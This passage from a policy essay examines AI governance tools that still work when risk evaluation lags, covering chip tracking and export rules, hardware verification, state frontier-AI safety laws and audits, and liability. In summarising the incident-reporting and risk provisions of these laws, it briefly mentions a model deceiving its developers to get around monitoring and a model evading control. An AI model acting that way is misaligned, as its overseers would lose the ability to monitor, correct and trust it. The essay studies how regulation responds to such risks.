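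These options differ greatly in strength. A company willing to smuggle chips would presumably also sign a false statement about them. In the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, inspections need only be "periodic". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that an owner with advance warning could hide the evidence. The same version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

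The bill had nearly reached that point by early December 2026. Congressional leaders had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The last committee chairman whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the final package.

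The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions that of course they could do it. The claim relies on his recollection, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

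Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. On 30 November it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and that Nvidia will visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be.

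Fleet Intelligence uses a small open-source program on the customer's server. The program reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. The data it sends includes power use, temperature and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026).

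Nvidia's requirement that customers install a location-tracking tool weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, since the company would be unlikely to require a tool that it thought could not work. But the requirement does not show that tracking will catch smugglers. Nvidia has given no starting date and has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit. The requirement also applies to established businesses that have agreed to cooperate, while officials most want to find chips held by people who have not.

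### Renting chips instead of buying them

Even a perfect location check can miss what matters to a regulator, because the user of a chip may be in another country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to deal with this in November 2026 by regulating remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of computing power, measured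 as "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to a restricted company, its operator must get permission, even though the original sale was lawful. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal to provide this information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before selling.

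The rule relies on paperwork because the chips do not identify who is renting them. It works only if companies ask their customers the right questions and get honest answers. Workload attestation could eventually help by recording how much computing each customer used, but someone would still have to identify the customer.

### Why a chip cannot detect danger

A chip can reveal at most where it is, how much computing it does and perhaps what type of work it is doing. A training run is an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which look much the same whether the model is learning to translate contracts or to design pathogens. The difference lies in the training data and in the finished model's capabilities, which risk evaluation is supposed to measure.

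A chip could check for a signed certificate from a testing laboratory and block any model without one. This would make a safety-testing requirement harder to break, but the laboratory would still have to do the testing, and the hardware would not improve the tests. If reliable results come too late, the chip will either block harmless models while their developers wait or accept certificates that are weak evidence of safety.

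Hardware can enforce a rule, but the content of the rule has to come from elsewhere. Export law supplies a list of countries, and a legislature could supply a compute threshold. If the threshold is a poor proxy for danger, chips that enforce it perfectly will reproduce all of its mistakes. Those mistakes may even do more harm, because a chip stops when its licence expires, whereas an official who sees that the threshold makes no sense in some case can wait before acting.

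Chip controls could still be useful when evaluation lags. A renewable licence would let a regulator stop a model on a developer's servers if worrying results arrived late. Like staged release, this would allow more time for a decision but would not speed up evaluation, and it would not help with models whose weights are public.

### Older chips and smaller training runs

New hardware features do not affect chips already in use. A software update can add location checks to some of these chips, but only if the owner installs it and keeps the chip online, which a smuggler has good reason not to do. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, comes from smuggled chips. These chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, but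 that will take years.

A country can also avoid controls built into foreign chips by making its own. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) found no sign that the American decision to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips had changed China's effort to build an AI industry without foreign technology. If that effort succeeds, controls that American law places on American chips will matter less.

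The table uses rough arithmetic to show how few chips a developer needs. It compares 750 H100-class chips with 45,000. A restricted company may rent roughly 750 from one data centre before the supplier needs a licence, because the limit in the remote-access rule is equivalent to about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The larger figure is a tenth of the estimated number of such chips smuggled into China in two years. The table assumes that chips run at 40% of their maximum speed at 16-bit precision.

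| Size of training run | Time with 750 chips | Time with 45,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek's R1-Zero, including its base model) | 5 months | 2.5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 13 months | 6 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York threshold) | 11 years | 2 months |

The limit would make a training run at the American threshold impractical on rented chips at one site. But a company could train something like R1-Zero in about five months without reaching it, and better methods will shorten that time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that more efficient algorithms and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint, and that people will find a way around any single point of control. This is a persuasive argument against relying on chip controls alone, but a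 less persuasive one against using them at all, since training would take five months instead of a few days and the delay gives others time to prepare.

### Verifying an international agreement

Controls built into chips may be more useful for agreements between governments than for regulation within one country. Two rival states could agree to limit the size of their training runs, but neither would let the other inspect its models and data. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) expect AI to be particularly hard to govern internationally because it is intangible and general-purpose. They propose building flexible guarantees into the processors.

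Under a simple agreement between two governments, each might declare its data centres and give the other a list of the chips in them. Every chip would keep a signed count of its operations and a record of which other chips it exchanged data with. Inspectors would collect these records, add up the operations of chips that worked together, and compare the totals with the agreed limit. They would also open a random sample of chips to look for tampering. The inspectors would learn how large each training run was without seeing the model.

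CNAS recommends starting with "tamper-evident" chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent trace, and argues that these could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. A stronger design would depend less on visits but would take longer to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that any mechanism has to protect the owner's secrets and work with many arrangements of chips, and that governments should consider how long the mechanism would take to produce at scale.

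Two problems remain even if the chips work as intended. Each government would suspect that the other had designed a hidden weakness into its own chips, so both would need to examine the designs and check that the factories followed them. Signed records also cover only the chips that a government declares. Based on the figures in the table, 45,000 hidden chips could complete a run at the American threshold in two months. An agreement would therefore need a reliable count of all existing chips, drawn from factory output and sales records, and each year of unrecorded sales makes that count harder to establish.

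### Who enforces the rules, and on whom

Nvidia, a private company, enforces this requirement itself. It decides which customers have to install the tool, receives their data and inspects their premises. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed its procedures or any penalties for customers who don't comply. A cloud company in Malaysia that Nvidia wrongly suspected of smuggling would not know what evidence to provide or who would hear its appeal, and would have few other places to buy comparable chips.

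The tool's purpose is at least partly public, because Nvidia says it will support audits by BIS. A law would improve on this by giving officials the final decision and customers a procedure for contesting it. But attaching the Chip Security Act to the defence bill is a poor way to earn acceptance. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that doing so has inhibited debate about a new kind of export control.

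The remote-access rule raises harder questions about procedure. It regulates what foreign companies do with chips they already own. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported legislation to give it that authority. Congress has not yet passed that legislation. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to think this unfair, since they could not be expected to follow a rule that officials had told them did not exist.

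Export conditions are usually defended on the grounds that a country may set them and that buyers who dislike them can shop elsewhere, but this is less convincing when there are few comparable suppliers. The US rule also treats buyers differently by nationality. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month. An honest Malaysian company therefore faces a licence requirement that its American competitor next door can avoid. American headquarters may be a sensible proxy for a low risk of smuggling, but the people it misclassifies had no vote in choosing it.

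### Surveillance, backdoors and the Clipper chip

Owners also worry about what a chip might report and who might control it. In summer 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and American plans for location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers lose trust in the company.

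The Clipper chip is the obvious precedent. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted it for encrypting telephone calls. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys so investigators with legal authority could listen. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could tap. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

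Defenders of location checks can fairly reply that Clipper gave officials access to what people said, while a delay measurement contains no information about the owner's work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the check would use attestation features that chips already have, so it would create no new hardware vulnerability. A good design can also leave the owner in charge. CNAS (2025) recommends software that lets owners prove that their chips are not in China. This respects owners more than the secret trackers that American authorities have placed in some shipments (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025).

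Fleet Intelligence fits this defence less well because it also collects data on temperature and power use. These figures help customers manage data centres, but Nvidia could use them to estimate how busy its customers are. If the only purpose is to find smuggled chips, a proportionate rule would require the chip's identity and the delay, and leave the rest optional.

The reply fails for licences, because a chip that stops when its licence expires gives whoever issues the licences the power to shut down computers in other countries, which is what the Chinese government says it fears. An attacker who stole the signing key might be able to shut them down too, including any used by hospitals or banks. Foster's proposal would therefore need a much stronger justification than the Chip Security Act, along with independent control of the keys, a long grace period and a quick way to appeal.

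### The four test cases

A location check would hardly affect the developer of the large harmless model, who would only need to install free software like the tool described in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A licence tied to a compute threshold would be a much greater burden, because a delayed renewal could halt the translation service. The chips' records would not help the developer show that the model was harmless, because they would contain only the size of the training run.

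None of the four functions would catch a small but dangerous model. A team could train it on a modest number of chips in a country where anyone may buy them, so its location and compute would both look ordinary. Even if every advanced chip needed a licence, an official would have no reason to refuse the team's application.

A model made stronger after release runs on the same chips as before. Heavier use might appear in the chips' records, but a popular product would leave similar records. Once someone discovered the danger, a regulator could in theory block the model on licensed chips, which might identify it by a digital fingerprint of its weights. A user could evade the block by changing the weights very slightly. The regulator could instead suspend the licences of whole data centres, but that would also stop all the harmless work done there.

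Hardware controls could help most with models that developers use only internally. Chips count operations whether or not a company releases the resulting model, so workload records could alert a regulator to a very large unannounced project without relying on the developer to report it. The regulator would learn only that the project existed and how big it was, but that is enough to start asking questions. The tools now in use and the Chip Security Act don't address this problem, because they apply to chips outside the United States, while the leading American developers can train and use their most advanced models domestically.

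## Mandatory safety processes and audits

Officials can learn about a developer's internal models without inspecting its chips if the law requires the developer to report how it manages risk. California already does this, and New York and Illinois will follow. Under these laws, companies must write safety plans, follow them and disclose some of the results. But parts of the plans are a form of risk evaluation, and those parts are much less useful if evaluation always comes late.

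### Regulating the plan

Management-based regulation requires a company to plan for, control and document its own risks, without prescribing the result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from two more familiar kinds of rule by when the government intervenes. Technology-based rules dictate the equipment or methods a company uses, and performance-based rules limit the resulting harm. Management-based rules apply earlier, while the company is deciding how to work.

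For example, the government could require a chicken processing factory to use a certain type of oven, keep the share of chickens with salmonella under a set limit, or write a plan identifying where contamination could occur and how to prevent it. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring such plans for meat and poultry because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses.

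The factory starts with a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It then identifies its critical control points, the stages at which it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature for a cooker. The factory also decides how often to check the temperature and what to do when it is too low. Its response must include finding the cause and keeping contaminated food off the market. Inspectors can read the plan, examine the factory's records and take samples, but they do not approve the plan in advance.

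### When planning rules make sense

Coglianese and Lazer argue that when a government can measure harm cheaply, it can regulate the result and let companies find the least expensive way to achieve it. When companies work in similar ways and use stable technology, the government can prescribe the technology. The theoretical case for management-based regulation is strong when neither of these conditions holds.

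Mandatory safety processes and audits seem to suit advanced AI. A government can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, and the tests it could use instead arrive late. Developers also change their methods quickly, so it is hard to prescribe most of what they do.

But Coglianese and Lazer also assume that companies understand their own risks better than the government does. An AI developer knows more than the government about how it trained a model, who can copy the weights and what its staff are worried about. If evaluation permanently lags, though, the developer may not know what the model can do, and a planning rule that draws on the company's knowledge can't fill that gap.

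Scientists established long ago how hot chicken must get to kill salmonella, so a food factory can set a temperature limit and rely on it. AI developers have no comparable safety limit.

The American chemical-safety rules that followed the Bhopal disaster may be a better model. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes companies rank their processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and any previous incidents. Companies must then write procedures for normal operation and emergencies, certify them every year, and audit their compliance every three years. They can do most of this without calculating the probability of an explosion. AI companies could do something similar by listing the ways people might misuse a model. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not do this systematically.

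### What the laws require

*California SB 53* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons such as pathogens, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

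The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, from setting danger thresholds to securing unreleased weights. The developer reviews the framework every year and must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. It publishes summaries of its risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

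New York's RAISE Act is similar but somewhat firmer. According to the New York State Senate, a company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay fees, and that the state can write further rules. The final law omits the original bill's audit requirement.

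The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists the same ten topics as California's law and requires an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent audit and only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

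The EU's equivalent is the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties bind them whether or not they sign. The chapter's ten commitments require signatories to identify and analyse the systemic risks of their models, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and apply safeguards until they are. Signatories must also secure their models, make particular people responsible for each task, report serious incidents and keep records.

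The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

In September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a White House accord that promises some of the same measures. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These would all be useful even if risk evaluation lagged. But the accord is voluntary, so it does not legally bind a company to keep its auditor. From 2028, the Illinois act will penalize companies that fail to have an audit.

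### How much survives without timely evaluation

A duty remains workable when risk evaluation cannot keep up, provided a company can carry it out and an official can check it without knowing how dangerous the model is. Five of the ten topics in the California and Illinois frameworks meet this condition: adopting recognised standards, updating the framework, securing the model weights, responding to incidents, and setting up internal governance.

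The other five depend on evaluation: setting and assessing danger thresholds, applying safeguards based on the results, reviewing the assessments before release, having outsiders assess the risks, and assessing internal use. Companies would still run tests and write up the results, but their safeguards would depend on those results. So California and Illinois have in effect put an evaluation-gated rule inside a process law.

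About the same share of the EU Code still works without test results. The commitments on security, responsibility, incidents and documentation don't need them, while those on analysing risk and deciding whether it is acceptable clearly do. The remaining four partly depend on them. For example, a company can list possible risks without testing a model, but it can't show that its safeguards are sufficient.

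The surviving duties differ in strength.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No section on this | Yes | Companies promise not to retaliate |
| Secure model weights | Company describes and follows its own practices | Much the same | Same as California | Security must cover insiders and outside criminals |
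| Assign responsibility | Company describes its internal governance | Much the same | Same, and an auditor checks the role of senior staff | Companies assign responsibility for managing each risk |
| Audit whether the company follows its procedures | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No, though outside evaluators often have to test the model |

About half of each law does not depend on evaluating risk. This half mostly protects the model from theft, preserves evidence and helps officials find out when something has gone wrong. It includes very little that would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, because the rules on release depend on evaluation.

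Even the incident reporting requirements are narrower than they look. California and Illinois require developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if they judge that the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring a report of every theft of weights and every serious loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt.

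Whistleblower protection depends less on evaluation. In California, an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. The main gap is that these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. The sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include no such protection.

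### What an auditor can establish

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test each model for biological dangers before release, that a named executive will approve the release, and that no more than 40 employees can copy the weights. An auditor can check these promises without knowing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. She can compare the date of the experts' report with the release date, look for the executive's approval, and count the accounts with access. She can also report that the experts got four days after asking for six weeks.

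An auditor can establish that a company kept its promises, but not that its model is safe. The Illinois audit largely reflects this limit, so a company could pass it and still release a very dangerous model. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety.

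*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to show how far people can trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its internal models and how it makes decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

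Moving up these levels makes a company's claims about itself more trustworthy, but it doesn't add knowledge that the company lacks. If nobody at the company knows what a model can do, an auditor who has ruled out deception won't know either. Higher levels are still useful for checking claims about security, staff access or the size of a training run, because the company knows these facts and may have a reason to misstate them.

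Audits can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It recommends periodic reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance, automated monitoring of fast-changing ones, and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Illinois requires only the annual audit, which is much better suited to governance than to software.

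### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence that planning rules can work comes from pollution regulation. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to track them through the plant and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, but the rule is still about as weak as a planning rule can be, because the company does not have to follow the plan and the public cannot read it.

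Fourteen states had adopted some kind of planning law. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in the fourteen states with those elsewhere. The comparison was needed because toxic releases were falling across the country anyway. Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. But the effect lasted only about six years. Companies may have run out of cheap improvements, or managers may have stopped paying attention once planning became routine.

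The figures come from the plants' own reports. When a plant's use of a chemical falls below a certain amount, it no longer has to report its releases, so they seem to drop to zero. In a later paper, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that these missing reports could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

These results only partly carry over to AI. Toxic chemicals cost money, so a plant that looks for ways to use less of them may find savings. Coglianese and Lazer point out that planning rules can work by making companies look for improvements that benefit both themselves and the public. AI developers will find some of these, such as better security for model weights, since theft hurts the company too. But delaying a profitable release to prevent an unlikely catastrophe mostly benefits other people, and a plan alone is unlikely to make a company do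 it.

The results for food are encouraging but harder to interpret. In the Department of Agriculture's tests, about 20% of chicken samples contained salmonella before the 1996 rule, and about 10% did in the first few years after it. The figure rose to about 16% in 2005 before falling again. Minor and Parrett (2017) estimated that a similar rule for fruit juice prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. But both rules combined plans with measurable targets. Meat and poultry plants had to meet limits on salmonella, and juice makers had to reduce the number of microbes by a fixed factor. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much the plans would have achieved alone, which is what an AI regulator that can't measure results most needs to know.

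There is also good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants there. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

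The Illinois General Assembly removed the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A state could assign auditors at random and pay them from fees on developers, if there were enough qualified auditors. It could also have a second team recheck part of each audit. Rechecking would work for access records and release dates, though not for a judgement that a model's risk was acceptable.

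### When the plan is only paper

Critics of process laws worry that companies will produce impressive documents and change nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself warns that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". Low fines make this more likely. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Illinois can charge up to $3 million for repeated violations. A developer just large enough for the heavier duties has revenue of about $42 million a month. If waiting a month for a safety review cost it only 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $2.1 million, roughly twice California's maximum penalty for skipping the review. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $15 million for the same company and much more for the leading developers.

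Companies also write the standard they have to meet, a problem that larger penalties would not solve. A developer that promises to wait for outside tests breaks the law if it releases a model before those tests are done, while a competitor that promises only to "consider" outside tests can legally release its model at the same time. The law thus discourages clear commitments. A company can also weaken a commitment it has already made, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

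Defenders of these laws can reply that secrecy would be worse. Once frameworks are public, customers, journalists and legislators can compare them, and a company can be asked to explain why its promises are much vaguer than its competitors'. Companies may also know better ways to reduce their risks than a legislature would. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to follow rules they consider reasonable, and they tend to consider their own organisation's rules reasonable. After an accident, investigators can also use dated records to see who knew what, and the state can punish a company that invented a test result for making a false statement.

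This reply is convincing for procedures but much less so for judgements about risk. California and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that claims to have run a test but has no record of it does not meet that condition. However, a company that relies on a poor test and reports a low risk may well meet it, especially if nobody has a better test.

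Lawmakers could therefore set minimum requirements for the duties that don't depend on evaluating risk, and leave companies more freedom over the rest. They could specify how long developers must keep logs, which thefts and failures they must report, and who must approve a release. This would remove much of the advantage of making vague promises, without requiring agreement on how to measure danger.

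### The four test cases

Process laws work best for a model that a developer uses only internally. The summaries the developer sends to the state may be wrong or late, but an employee can still report concerns, and in Illinois an auditor will be able to check whether the company followed its own procedures for internal models. These duties give outsiders several chances to discover the model, some of which do not depend on management deciding that there is something to report. They would not stop the company from using the model.

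The developer of the large harmless model has to complete paperwork and, in Illinois, undergo an audit, which is a light burden for a company of that size. The requirements are also flexible, because the developer can write a framework suited to a model that only translates and summarises. The developer is not exempt from the law if it shows that the model is harmless, but it has less need for an exemption because the law does not stop it from selling the model.

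The small dangerous model again falls below the American compute threshold. California's legislators foresaw this and included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. A short planning duty for anyone who trains a model on dangerous biological data would take little effort to meet and would at least make the team think about misuse. But the plan would miss the danger if the team did not recognise it, and a malicious team would not write one.

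The American laws mostly require no response when outsiders make a model stronger after release, for example with a new scaffold. A developer has to publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version, but in this case the developer hasn't modified the model. Its annual review might pick up the scaffold, but up to a year late. The EU Code is better, because signatories promise to monitor their models after release and update their reports when the risk changes. A company can watch for published scaffolds without running tests, but it would need to test a particular scaffold to find out how much it matters.

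### Who decides what the duties mean

The Illinois act has strong input legitimacy. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties. Legislators chose the ten topics, but they left companies to decide most of what goes under each, including how much risk to accept on behalf of people who will never use the product. The usual defence of management-based regulation is that companies have better information than the government. That may justify letting them choose the method, but not letting them decide how much danger other people should face.

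Letting a company set its own danger threshold is harder to accept when evaluation permanently lags behind. With reliable tests, outsiders could see that the threshold was too high and object before the model was released. Without them, the company's interpretation usually stands until something goes wrong. The company also decides, at least at first, whether a model is "substantially modified" and whether an incident is serious enough to report.

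Outsiders have few ways to challenge these decisions. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe what they removed and why. In Illinois, even the attorney general receives only a copy of the auditor's report that the company has redacted, and has to judge the company's compliance from that copy.

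It would be fairer to let companies choose their methods while a public body decides what the law's terms mean. New York comes closest to this, because its new office can write rules and could define "in detail" strictly enough that a vague framework would not count. Illinois could similarly improve its law by giving officials the full audit report under the same confidentiality rules that already bind the auditor.

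## Liability and insurance

Liability law lets a company judge how much danger other people should face, as process laws do, but makes the company pay if someone gets hurt. In principle, only developers whose models cause harm owe damages, and no official has to evaluate a model beforehand. But a court can act only after the harm, so the law protects people beforehand only by giving companies a reason to be careful. That reason is weak if a company doubts that its victims will sue, win and collect.

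### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the more common rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that courts mainly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

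In Shavell's basic model, a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of spending for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. The table uses invented numbers for an accident that would do $100 million of harm.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Expected cost to a company that can pay only $20 million |
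| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| $1 million | 2% | $2 million | $3 million | $1.4 million |
| $3 million | 1% | $1 million | $4 million | $3.2 million |

Society does best if the company spends $1 million. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for the whole accident bears the total cost, so it spends $1 million. Under negligence, the court sets $1 million as the standard of care. The company would owe nothing for accidents if it met the standard, but $5 million on average if it spent nothing, so it again spends $1 million.

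To set the right standard of care, a court applying a negligence rule has to know how much each level of care reduces the chance of an accident. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred and what caused it.

A permanent lag in risk evaluation makes negligence cases much harder to decide. Researchers may understand the model well by the time of the trial, but the court has to ask what a reasonable developer would have done at release. The developer can argue that nobody could have known then what the model could do, and this defence gets stronger the later the evaluation comes. A court could still hold a developer liable for obvious carelessness, such as leaving a model's weights unprotected.

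Under strict liability, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. It still has to guess how dangerous its model is, but it pays if it guesses too low, so it has a reason to investigate, add safeguards or wait. Strict liability also gives it a reason to take fewer risks. Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing however many models it releases, and Shavell shows that this leads to too much of the risky activity.

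Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI is "abnormally dangerous", a category courts apply to activities such as blasting and keeping tigers because they can seriously hurt others even when people are careful. But if a court had to decide whether each model was abnormally dangerous, it would still have to evaluate risk. A legislature could avoid this by applying strict liability to a broad class of models. However, a developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to the public, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

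### Who knows, who can pay and who will be sued

Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability with safety regulation still frames the debate. The working-paper version, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), considers whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

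Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the average. A single standard is therefore too strict for the safer companies and too weak for the more dangerous ones, whereas liability lets each company match its care to its own risk. This advantage shrinks if risk evaluation falls behind and developers don't know what their models can do. A developer that underestimates the danger will take too little care under liability.

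Shavell combines the other two weaknesses in one expression:

expected payment = chance of harm × chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

He finds that using both systems is generally best. Companies have to meet a minimum standard and also pay for any harm they do. The more dangerous companies then take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower. But if companies have few assets, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and only the standard makes companies take care. The same large AI developer could be in both situations. It can easily pay for a harm of $100 million, so liability gives it a good reason to prevent one. But it may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, the harm that most worries supporters of AI regulation.

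Liability incurs court costs only after someone gets hurt, while inspectors have to be paid every year. But the expense of resolving claims reduces this advantage. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers' fees and other costs equal or exceed what victims receive.

### A company can lose only what it has

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. Liability then gives it too little reason to be careful. In the last column of the table, a company that can pay only $20 million faces an expected cost of $1 million if it takes no care and $1.4 million if it takes the right amount, so it takes none.

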